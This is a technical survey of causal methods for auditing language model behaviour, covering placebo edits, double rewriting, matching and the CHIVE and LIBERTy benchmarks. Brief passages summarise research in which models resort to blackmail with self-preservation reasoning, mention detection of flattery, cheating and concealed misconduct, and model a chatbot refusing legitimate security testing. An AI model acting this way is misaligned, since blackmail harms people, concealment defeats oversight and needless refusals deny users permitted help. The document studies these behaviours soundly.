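In practice, the placebo should at least change about as much of the text as the target edit does. When *Compared to What?* paraphrased patients' descriptions of their symptoms, changing 5% of the tokens altered 6% of a model's answers about whether the patient could manage at home, and changing 60% altered 14%. A one-word gender swap could therefore look harmless if the placebo were a complete rewrite, while a placebo much smaller than the target edit would exaggerate the edit's effect. To avoid this, *Compared to What?* calculated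 what fraction of the tokens each target edit changed, then gave a language model up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that fraction. A simpler placebo adds the same irrelevant sentence to every prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

### How many effects survived

In its main experiment, *Compared to What?* revisits MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The dataset has 100 patient descriptions and four edits, which swap the gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add colourful language. Two Llama models answered three questions about each patient's care. Five measures of how the answers changed brought the total to 120 tests.

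After correction for multiple tests, only 5 of the 120 effects were significantly larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the placebo. Colourful language changed the smaller model's answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than the fixed sentence did, but only 17 points more often than the matched paraphrase. Half of the colourful edits changed at least 53% of the tokens, so adding one sentence was a much weaker treatment. Even the matched paraphrases often changed too little text when the target edit was a long rewrite. A placebo that changes too little makes the target edit's effect look larger, so the null results are more convincing and the five positive ones slightly less so.

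An edit's effect can exceed the random variation in replies to the unchanged prompt and still fail a comparison with a placebo, in this case a paraphrase. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed the first check, but 12 of those 14 failed the second. The two checks used different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain all of the difference in results.

*Compared to What?* applied the paraphrase control to three other datasets:

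| Dataset | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Pain: whether to treat a patient's pain | Race and gender | 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, but in 4 of the 5 the matched paraphrase also had a significant effect |
| DiscrimEval: yes-or-no decisions about people | Race, gender and age | None of 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase |
| Bias in Bios: whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse | Gender | Significantly larger effect than the paraphrase |

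The last result shows that a real effect can pass the test. Swapping a biography to female lowered the logit lead of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer because the leads varied widely and few were close to zero. For Qwen3-32B, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The test also passed a simpler check, in which researchers swapped a patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

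The null results need careful interpretation because most of these tests compare how much the answers changed and ignore the direction. Suppose a gender swap turns 15 out of 100 decisions from "treat" to "do not treat", while a paraphrase turns 8 in that direction and 7 in the other. Both edits change 15% of the decisions, but the gender swap lowers the treatment rate by 15 points and the paraphrase lowers it by 1. The DiscrimEval result has this problem. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's logit lead for "yes" by an average of 1.00. Paraphrases moved the answers by similar amounts, but the tests did not measure whether those shifts were consistently in one direction, so race may still have a consistent effect.

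A paraphrase may also change the meaning by accident, especially in a medical case, where a slight change of emphasis can suggest a different diagnosis. The placebo is then partly active, so the target edit needs a larger effect to stand out from it. For both reasons, concluding that an edit has no larger effect than a paraphrase is weaker than concluding that it has no effect.

### A worked example with 30 replies per version

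Suppose a model often refuses to help a company test the security of its own website, and a researcher suspects that the word "attack" in the request causes the refusals. The target edit replaces "attack" with "test". The placebo edit changes one word elsewhere in the request without changing the request's meaning.

| Version | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 30 | 0.8 |
| Placebo edit | 21 of 30 | 0.7 |
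| Target edit | 9 of 30 | 0.3 |

The target edit lowers the refusal rate by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 compared with the original, and by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 compared with the placebo. The standard error of the second figure is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.118,

so its 95% confidence interval is 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.118, or roughly 0.17 to 0.63. The word probably matters, but the experiment leaves its effect very uncertain.

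The placebo lowered the rate by 0.1, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.32, so the researcher cannot tell whether rewording has any effect. Dropping the placebo for that reason and reporting 0.5 would be a mistake, because thirty replies are too few to rule out a sizeable placebo effect.

The interval of 0.17 to 0.63 also reflects only the randomness in replies to these prompts. A different placebo edit might have had a different refusal rate. If the true rates for such edits have a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval for the effect relative to a typical placebo widens to about 0.03 to 0.77. Drawing three replies to each of ten placebo edits, instead of 30 replies to one, narrows it to about 0.16 to 0.64. The researcher should vary the wording of the target edit for the same reason.

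### Running the experiments automatically

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to run such experiments on thousands of behaviours. It first samples 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A second model then screens the replies for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it, such as whether a reply misstates the function's range. The question then stays fixed, which keeps the definition from shifting to match whatever the edits happen to change.

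In the third step, an AI agent investigates each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments, drawing a fresh batch of replies to every edited prompt. Finally, a judge model checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than treating the written explanations as ground truth, since many explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

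CHIVE compares each edited prompt with the unedited one, the control that *Compared to What?* criticises. Some of its other features reduce the risk of attributing an effect to the wrong cause. An edit counts as changing the behaviour only if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if it moves the rate by 15 or less. For the evaluation data, another agent redid each edit from a written description, and about 90% of the results held up. An effect that depended on one accidental choice of words would be unlikely to pass this check. A further filter removed about 10% of the edits for changing more than one factor.

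These results provided a test for interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
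- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features, each with a short label.

None of the tools helped. The scores below show how well Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of 1,294 edits on Gemma. The measure is AUROC, the chance that Claude gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to a randomly chosen edit that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

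| Information available to the predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

Tests with a second target model and two other predictors also found no benefit. One predictor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

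The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly identified the cause for only three. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had come up with xqc as an example, and lowered its estimated probability that the edit would work from 0.56 to 0.32.

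Karvonen and colleagues limit their conclusion for several reasons. Anyone who can sample from the model can find the right answers by running the edits, whereas developers mostly need these tools when they have no such check. The behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones might have clearer internal representations. Finally, developers often use the tools to find out what a model believed, such as whether it recognised that it was concealing misconduct, which can be useful to know even if it does not predict the effect of an edit.

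The test also excluded tools that change activations, since these could be used to approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. Every behaviour had a cause that a prompt edit could reveal, so the conversation contained much of the evidence. The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a model to hide an unusual trait, which can show up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt.

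Even so, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive. That seems right even for claims about what a model believed, which often imply a cause. For example, "The model thought it had permission" is reassuring mainly if the model would have behaved differently without that belief.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later used CHIVE's method to make some of the training data for a model that answers questions about its own behaviour. On a different set of tests, which included detecting flattery and cheating, the trained model averaged an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the conversation and 0.796 for activation oracles.

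### Edits that change several things at once

A placebo edit can control for the effects of rewording, but it cannot separate two meaningful changes that always occur together. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) criticises a study that used Chinese prompts to simulate Chinese participants and English prompts to simulate American ones. Suppose the simulated Chinese participants scored 6 points higher on average. The language could account for 5 points and the stated nationality for 1, or the reverse. Crossing the two factors, by testing both nationalities in both languages, would separate their effects.

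Sometimes the model infers a second change that the prompt doesn't state. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a shopper considering 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. Only the price changed between prompts. But when the researchers asked the model to fill in other details, a higher price led to answers in which the shopper had paid more last time, a rival product cost more and the product had a later expiry date. As the price rose, the simulated shoppers became more willing to buy at first and then less willing. In a survey of about 1,000 people, willingness to buy fell steadily as the price rose.

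Stating the other details in the prompt holds them fixed but also draws attention to them. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Adding facts about the shoppers improved the predictions up to a point, then made them less accurate. Telling the model that it was predicting the results of an experiment with randomly chosen prices worked better. For GPT-4o mini, this reduced the average error in the predicted probability of a purchase from 0.53 to 0.40.

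If a researcher wants to know how a stated price affects the model's answer, the original experiment measures that, and the details the model infers from the price are part of that effect. Those details become a confounder if the researcher wants the effect of price in a shop where everything else stays the same. People may also fill in missing details, as *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) points out, so experiments on human participants do not avoid the problem entirely.

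A model can also undo an edit by writing a deleted reasoning step again a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled the reasoning until the deleted idea was completely absent, then compared the final decisions. They applied this to scenarios where models resort to blackmail and their reasoning sometimes mentions self-preservation. Removing those mentions had little effect on the decision, so the stated motive was probably not the main cause. Compared with resampling, edits that the model did not generate itself had small and unstable effects.

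### Rewriting twice

Features such as politeness or sentiment are spread across a whole text, so researchers often change them by asking a language model to rewrite the text. The rewriter tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of the intended and unintended changes, an error known as rewriting bias.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing two rewritten versions instead. To measure the effect of positive sentiment, for example, the rewriter makes a positive text negative, then makes the result positive again. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so neither should contain typos. Surgical trials use sham operations for a similar reason, so that both groups experience the side effects of surgery.

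Reber and colleagues study reward models, which score replies and help developers train chatbots. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model should penalise the typos but not care about the first letter. Two of the reviews received these scores:

| Original review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel and has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
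| Starts with a consonant and has no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Each rewrite switches the first letter between a vowel and a consonant. When the originals are compared with the first rewrites, starting with a vowel appears to have an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites of each review gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, so the large negative effect came from the typos.

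The derivation divides a text into three parts. Let w be 1 if the text has the feature of interest and 0 if not, let z stand for everything the rewriter leaves alone, and let e stand for everything else it might change. Suppose the score is a(w, z) + b(e). For a text that starts with the feature, the three scores are:

- original: a(1, z) + b(e₀)
- rewritten once: a(0, z) + b(e₁)
- rewritten twice: a(1, z) + b(e₂)

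The true effect is a(1, z) − a(0, z). Subtracting the second score from the first gives the true effect plus a rewriting bias of b(e₀) − b(e₁). Subtracting the second score from the third gives the true effect plus b(e₂) − b(e₁), which averages zero if e₁ and e₂ come from the same distribution. The same argument applies to texts that start without the feature, and RATE averages the results over all the texts.

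The key assumption is that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions. Suppose that making a text positive also adds exclamation marks, which raise the score by 0.3, while making it negative adds none. RATE will then overestimate the effect of sentiment by 0.3, and using more texts will not remove this error.

The derivation also assumes that the side effects add the same amount to the score with or without the feature. Suppose a positive review scores 5 and a negative one scores 4 without typos, but both score 3 with typos. Sentiment then has an effect of 1 on clean reviews and no effect on reviews with typos. RATE would give an effect of 1 for both, because it compares only cleaned-up versions. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions that show the method can work, and do not claim that they always hold.

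In experiments by Reber and colleagues, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added typos to more of the words, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. The RATE estimate also stayed close to zero when they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. The correct answer was zero or nearly zero in both tests, so the tests are better evidence that RATE removes false effects than that it measures real ones accurately. When they applied RATE to widely used reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short replies suggested. One model, designed partly to reduce a bias towards long replies, had improved less than it seemed.

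*VoirDire* (2026) addresses imperfect rewrites in work on models that judge other models' answers. It divides each difference in scores into the effects of the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other unintended changes and random noise. The method can tolerate some errors if they are small compared with the intended change.

Rewriting a text twice cannot help when the text has no sensible counterpart. One reply in Reber and colleagues' data was a question about whether a user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. It had no clear sentiment to reverse, and two rewrites turned it into a question about folding them "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

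## Matching and balancing texts that cannot be edited cleanly

Some features of a text are hard to change without changing others. Seniority shows throughout a CV, from the job titles to the size of the budgets managed, so making a junior applicant senior would require inventing a new work history. An auditor with many CVs can instead compare ones that already differ in seniority but are otherwise alike. Epidemiologists study smoking in a similar way, because they can't assign people to smoke.

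In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) considered it intractable in most cases to generate a version of a text that differed in only one respect, such as its choice of adjectives. Language models have since made rewriting easy, but the rewrites also contain unintended changes, so comparing existing texts is still useful.

### Causal concept effects

A concept, in this literature, is a feature such as seniority or sentiment that a text can express in many different words. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, use two definitions of a concept's effect on a model f. The causal concept effect of changing concept C from c to c′ is

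CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where X is a text and f(X) is the model's output. The individual version applies to one text x:

ICaCE(x) = E[f(X) | x, do(C = c′)] − f(x).

The first formula gives an average treatment effect. In both formulas, the intervention changes whatever produces the text. For seniority, this means imagining the same applicant with a different career, writing a CV about that career.

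The auditor can run the model on any text, so the only thing missing is the CV this applicant would have written if the concept being tested were different. Matching substitutes another applicant's CV, x̃, for the missing one. The estimated individual effect is then f(x̃) − f(x), and averaging it over many texts estimates the CaCE. The auditor can choose the substitutes without using the model, and so can reuse them to test other models.

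### Which variables to hold fixed

The substitute should match the original on confounders, but not on everything. By Pearl's back-door criterion, adjusting for a set of variables is enough to remove confounding if the set contains nothing that the concept influences and blocks every path between the concept and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the concept.

The first part of the criterion rules out adjusting for mediators, the variables through which the concept acts. Suppose a degree adds 0.10 to a CV's score directly and also raises the chance that the applicant volunteers from 0.2 to 0.6, and volunteering adds 0.05 to the score. The total effect of a degree is 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.12. If the auditor compares only applicants with the same volunteering record, the estimate will be 0.10, the direct effect. Either effect may be worth knowing, so the auditor has to decide which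 one to estimate.

Gat and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reads a patient's message and suggests a diagnosis. One disease causes both a cough and a loss of taste, and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. When the cough is the concept under study, loss of taste is a confounder and the sore throat is a mediator. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite the message with a milder cough, allowing for the cough's effect on the throat. One rewrite made the sore throat milder too, while another left most of the sore throat's description unchanged.

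The auditor should also avoid matching on colliders, such as a restaurant review's star rating, which depends on both the food and the service. Matching on stars would tend to pair reviews describing good service and bad food with reviews describing bad service and good food, so the estimated effect of service would include the effect of food.

### Pairing similar texts

Exact matching has four steps:

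1. Choose the concept, the two values to compare and the confounders.
2. Label every text for each of these, by hand or with a classifier.
3. Pair each text that has the concept with one that lacks it and has the same values for all the confounders.
4. Run the model on both texts, subtract the outputs and average the differences.

In the original CV example, 80 of the 100 volunteers' CVs were senior, compared with 20 of the 100 others. To match on seniority, the auditor must pair each senior non-volunteer with four senior volunteers on average. Every pair then has a difference of zero, so the false gap of 0.24 disappears.

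Reusing CVs makes the estimate depend heavily on a few of them. If the auditor instead uses each CV only once, 20 senior pairs and 20 junior pairs remain. This changes the estimand, because half of the matched volunteers are senior, compared with 80% of the original volunteers.

A balance check then compares the two groups on each confounder. A common measure is the standardised mean difference, the difference between the groups' means divided by the standard deviation within groups. For seniority it is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 1.5 before matching and 0 afterwards. Many analysts treat values below about 0.1 as acceptable. This check doesn't use the scores, so the auditor can keep improving the matches without being influenced by the result.

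Exact matches become scarce as the number of confounders grows. Nearest-neighbour matching instead represents each text as a vector, called an embedding, and picks the most similar text that has the required value of the concept. The usual measure is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The embedding may capture things nobody thought to label, such as tone, but it may also give more weight to the subject of a text than to the confounder that matters. For example, two nurses' CVs may have similar embeddings even though one nurse is much more senior.

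Gat and colleagues trained an embedding to find matches. For each restaurant review, ChatGPT wrote some versions that changed the concept of interest and others that changed the wrong concept. Training moved each review closer to its correct counterfactuals and to other reviews with the same confounder values, and further from the rest. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a valid match would praise the food, atmosphere and service of another restaurant.

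Top-K matching averages the results from the K best matches:

(1/K) × Σ [f(x̃ᵢ) − f(x)].

If each match adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging ten matches reduces the standard deviation to about 0.09. But each additional match is less similar to the original. In one of Gat and colleagues' tests, the error began to rise at around 20 matches and by 100 was as large as with a single match. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the matches share.

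### Weighting texts by their propensity

The propensity score is the probability that a text has the concept, given its confounders. Here it is 0.8 for senior CVs and 0.2 for junior ones. An analyst can match texts on this score alone, or weight each text by 1 divided by the probability of the concept value it has, given its confounders.

| | Number of CVs | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
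| Senior, mentions volunteering | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Junior, mentions volunteering | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Senior, does not mention it | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Junior, does not mention it | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |

As with standardisation, both groups now have a mean score of 0.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Weighting reduces precision. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 64 for each group of 100.

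### A confounder that nobody recorded

Suppose the screener also adds 0.2 for a polished writing style, which the files don't record. At both levels of seniority, 75% of volunteers and 25% of the others write in that style. Volunteering still has no effect on the score.

| | Mention volunteering | Do not mention it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior CVs | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Junior CVs | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
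| All CVs, unadjusted | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Matching on seniority removes 0.24 of the gap and leaves 0.10, which is the effect of style multiplied by the difference in how common it is, 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.25). The balance check would still look perfect, because seniority is balanced and the auditor has no column for style. Adding more CVs would make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

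Style causes this bias because it is related to volunteering. In Gat and colleagues' model of restaurant reviews, style is independent of the concepts, so ignoring it doesn't bias the average effect. Matching on style still helps in small samples, where one group may contain more long or angry reviews by chance.

### Why text often violates positivity

The auditor could record as much about each CV as possible, but this makes positivity harder to satisfy. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million possible combinations (2²⁰), so 10,000 CVs would leave at least 99% of them empty. Some combinations may never occur, because the rest of a volunteer's CV often refers to the same charity work. A complete description of the text would include the mention of volunteering itself, so the propensity score would always be 0 or 1 and no comparison would be possible.

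Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study this problem for the effects of texts on readers and real-world outcomes. They divide a text into the focal attribute, such as a mention of volunteering, and everything else. The attribute's natural effect includes the effect of the language that usually accompanies it. Its isolated effect is the average difference in outcomes between texts with and without the attribute when the rest of the language has the same distribution in both groups. The same method could apply to a model's scores, with the model as the reader.

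Since nobody can write down "everything else" in full, the analyst summarises it as a vector r. Lin and colleagues then combine two estimates. One is an outcome model g(a, r), which predicts the outcome Y from the attribute a and the summary. The other is a propensity model, which supplies a weight γ equal to 1/P(a = 1 | r) for texts with the attribute and −1/P(a = 0 | r) for those without it. When the target is the average effect over the original texts, the estimate is

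mean[g(1, r) − g(0, r)] + mean[γ × (Y − g(a, r))].

The second term uses the outcome model's errors to correct the first. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either model is right, though neither can adjust for a confounder that r leaves out.

A detailed summary leaves out less, but it makes the attribute easier to predict and so produces more extreme weights. Lin and colleagues measure this trade-off with σ², the outcome model's mean squared error, which they call fidelity, and ν², the mean squared weight, which they call overlap. Lower is better for both. If half of the texts of every kind have the attribute, ν² is 4. In the CV example, where the shares are 80% and 20%, it is 6.25. If the shares were 99% and 1%, it would be about 101, and a single unusual CV could be given the weight of a hundred.

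These quantities also limit the bias from omitted variables:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

C_Y measures how much the omitted variables would improve the outcome model, and C_D measures how much they would change the weights. The analyst must choose plausible values for both. The robustness value, |estimate| / (σν), is how large C_Y × C_D must be before the bias could change the sign of the estimate.

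In the example with unrecorded style, the estimate is 0.10, σ is 0.087 and ν is 2.5, so the robustness value is about 0.46. Style accounts for all the remaining variation in scores, so C_Y is 1. Recording style would raise ν² from 6.25 to about 10.6, so C_D is about 0.83. The product of C_Y and C_D exceeds 0.46, so the bounds on the true effect, −0.08 to 0.28, include zero. The auditor couldn't calculate C_Y or C_D without seeing the style, but could ask whether an omitted variable that strong is plausible.

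Lin and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews with simulated counts of "helpful" votes, so they knew the true effects. As they increased the number of word categories in the summary from two to nine, overlap worsened but the estimates moved closer to the truth. The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs and compared the results with a clinical trial. Every estimate's 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. One rich embedding, MPNet, had especially poor overlap, but compressing it to 200 dimensions improved the overlap and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval.

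### Ranking causes correctly

Many explanation methods score the importance of each concept on an arbitrary scale, so Gat and colleagues propose a test called order-faithfulness. A method passes if, on average over datasets, it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal concept effect. A method could pass and still get the sizes wrong, for example by reporting effects of 0.02 and 0.01 as 0.5 and 0.4.

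The raw gap in the first CV example can fail this test. Suppose professional certificates add 0.10 to the score and are equally common in every group. The raw gap for certificates would be 0.10, which is correct, but the raw gap for volunteering would be 0.24 even though its true effect is 0.

Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on good enough counterfactuals are always order-faithful, and that any method using only the texts, the model's outputs and the concept's labels can fail to be. The second result holds because two models can give the same outputs on all the available texts even though different concepts cause those outputs. Suppose every volunteer in the pile of CVs writes in a polished style and nobody else does. One model adds 0.3 for volunteering, a second adds 0.3 for style, and both add 0.2 for certificates. Both models give the same score to every CV in the pile, so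 the method must give the same explanation for both. If it ranks volunteering above certificates, it is right about the first model and wrong about the second.

The general proof adds a hidden factor perfectly correlated with a concept in the observed data, then alters the model so that the factor reverses the order of two effects. The printed formula for the altered model has the wrong signs, but swapping them repairs the proof. The theorem shows that such a method can always be made to fail, but not how often it fails with real models.

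The positive result for counterfactuals follows almost directly from their definition. In the theorem, an approximate counterfactual is a text whose output differs from the true counterfactual's by an error that averages zero, so averaging over enough such texts gives the right effects and therefore the right order. The theorem doesn't show that any particular matching method or language model produces such texts. The matches in the example with unrecorded style don't meet the definition, because their errors average 0.10. An analyst who mistakes a mediator for a confounder will also choose the wrong texts, so the guarantee depends on a correct causal graph too.

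### CEBaB and the case for rewriting

To compare explanation methods, researchers need correct answers to check them against. For CEBaB, a benchmark released in 2022, annotators edited restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise). The change in a model's output between the original and edited reviews served as the reference effect.

Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to compare matching with counterfactuals written by language models. They explained five models that predicted star ratings, including two versions of Llama 2, and averaged the results over 24 concept changes. The error in the table combines three measures of distance between the estimated and reference effects, with zero meaning a perfect match.

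| Method | One match or rewrite | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a small T5 model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Nearest neighbour, embedding trained for matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Exact match on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Nearest neighbour, general sentence embedding | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbour, embedding trained to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
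| Random text with the required concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Match on propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Rewriting performed much better than matching but was far slower. ChatGPT took about 250 seconds to write one counterfactual for each of 100 reviews, while nearest-neighbour matching took 0.27 seconds. The quality of the available texts also limited matching. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool of possible matches, the error of their trained embedding fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

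Propensity matching did worse than choosing at random, probably because the score came from a classifier that read the whole review, including the words that expressed the concept. For service, such a score mostly reflects whether the service was good. A useful score would estimate how likely good service was given the food, noise and ambiance.

### LIBERTy and the case for matching

A human edit reflects only one person's idea of what would have been different. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on such edits by building the process that generates the texts. They specify a structural causal model of the concepts, sample values from it, and have GPT-4o turn the values into a text at temperature 0. They also give GPT-4o a template and a persona, which make the texts more varied and keep the story similar between each original and its counterfactual.

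To produce a counterfactual, the researchers keep the random noise, template and persona, change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it and generate the text again. In one dataset, a nurse's department is coded from 0 to 3 and partly depends on gender and race. For a Black male nurse, the equation for department rounds 0.9 plus noise to the nearest whole number. With noise of 0.8, the result is 2, psychiatric care. Changing the gender to female lowers 0.9 to 0.4, so the same noise gives 1, intensive care. In the published example, the regenerated text is an interview with a woman who works in intensive care.

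LIBERTy has three datasets:

- Interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse has experienced workplace violence.
- Posts on a medical forum, from which it predicts a disease.
- Personal statements from job applicants, from which it predicts the applicant's quality. The concepts include education, work experience and volunteering.

The texts average more than 300 words, and the test sets contain 932 to 1,317 pairs. Toker and colleagues explained the outputs of three models fine-tuned on the data (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two used without further training (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). They measured the error and how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two changes to the same text. Guessing would score about 0.5 on the ordering measure if ties were rare.

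| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, DeBERTa embedding trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Exact match on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Nearest neighbour, general sentence embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbour, DeBERTa embedding without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewrite by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
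| Erasing the concept from the model's activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

This time all five matching methods beat rewriting. The best method's advantage depended on the model. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the next-best method scored 0.52. Its embedding came from a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, so it may find good matches for DeBERTa partly because the two models are nearly identical. Toker and colleagues attribute its success to the task-specific training, but a similar embedding did no better than random matching on CEBaB when each method used a single match.

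The known counterfactuals also allow direct tests of the models. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o was relatively insensitive to race, gender and age, and suggest that its developers trained it to be. The CV results mostly fit that description, but in the workplace violence data GPT-4o was the most sensitive to race of the five models, at 0.72, compared with a true effect of 0.48 in the causal model.

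### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB favours methods that imitate human editing. People and language models both make small edits when asked to change one concept in a short review, so they produce similar texts. The 2023 figures support this argument, since the best method was a small model trained on human edits. LIBERTy's reference texts instead follow the equations that generated the data. Gemini had no access to those equations, whereas matching uses other texts generated by the same process.

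This probably explains part of the reversal, but two results don't fit the idea that Gemini failed mainly because it lacked information about how one concept affects another. Exact matching holds the mediators fixed, so it also leaves out those effects, yet it still beat rewriting. Among four prompts tested on the CV data, telling Gemini to keep every other concept fixed gave an error of 0.54, while telling it which mediators could change gave 0.57. Toker and colleagues describe the second prompt as the best and use it in their main results. The first prompt would have narrowed the gap but not closed it, because rewriting trailed the best matching method by 0.17 on those data.

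Another possible cause is that Gemini edited texts written by GPT-4o. Any bias from Gemini's rewriting would affect the comparison between an original and its edited version, but not the comparison between an original and a matched text, since GPT-4o wrote both. Toker and colleagues did not test this cause separately.

The reference texts also contain changes that a careful editor would avoid. In one published pair, the only concept that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new CV also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement, which the original does not. These additions count towards the reference effect because GPT-4o is part of the process that LIBERTy defines. LIBERTy would therefore penalise an edit that changed only the applicant's background for leaving them out.

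The two benchmarks measure different effects. An auditor who wants to know how a screener responds to particular words should prefer a clean edit with a suitable placebo. Matching is better for estimating how scores would change if applicants had different backgrounds and wrote about them as they normally would, provided the records include the important confounders.

### Matching inputs to test a network's concepts

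In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) use matching to test networks whose outputs are explained through labelled concepts. Their system, CCW-Net, gives a trained network an extra layer with a separate vector for each concept, such as "climb" or "dive" in an aircraft controller. The output depends only on these vectors. They wanted to know how much of the effect on the output came from concepts that were present.

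Each comparison uses two sets of inputs whose labels differ by one swap, such as "climb" for "dive". For every test input, the method draws a similar input from each set. The chance of choosing an input at distance d is proportional to exp(−d² / 2τ²), where τ controls how quickly the chance falls with distance. The method then combines concept vectors from the two matches and records how the output changes when each vector is switched.

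In the aircraft task, concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect in CCW-Net, compared with 50.0% in an earlier system. Two of the four concepts are present at any time, so an even spread would give 50%. The earlier system recognised the concepts nearly as accurately as CCW-Net, which shows that a network can label a concept correctly without relying on it in the expected way. If no input lies within a set distance, the method uses the nearest one, however far away, so poor overlap could go unnoticed.

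Matching failed altogether on a set of bird photographs covering 200 species and 112 visual attributes, because every bird of a species has the same attribute labels and too few inputs differed by a single swap. Rountree and colleagues instead set one concept at a time to "absent" and measured the change in output. Concepts that were present accounted for 91.3% of the effect in CCW-Net and 41.6% in a standard alternative. These figures are harder to interpret because CCW-Net's training pushes the vectors of absent concepts towards zero, so setting those vectors to zero should change little.

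## Treating training data as the experimental treatment

Work on training data is the closest machine learning comes to a clinical trial. A training run either includes a document or leaves it out, so it shows only one of two potential outcomes, just as a patient in a trial does. Seeing the other outcome requires training another model, which can cost millions of dollars.

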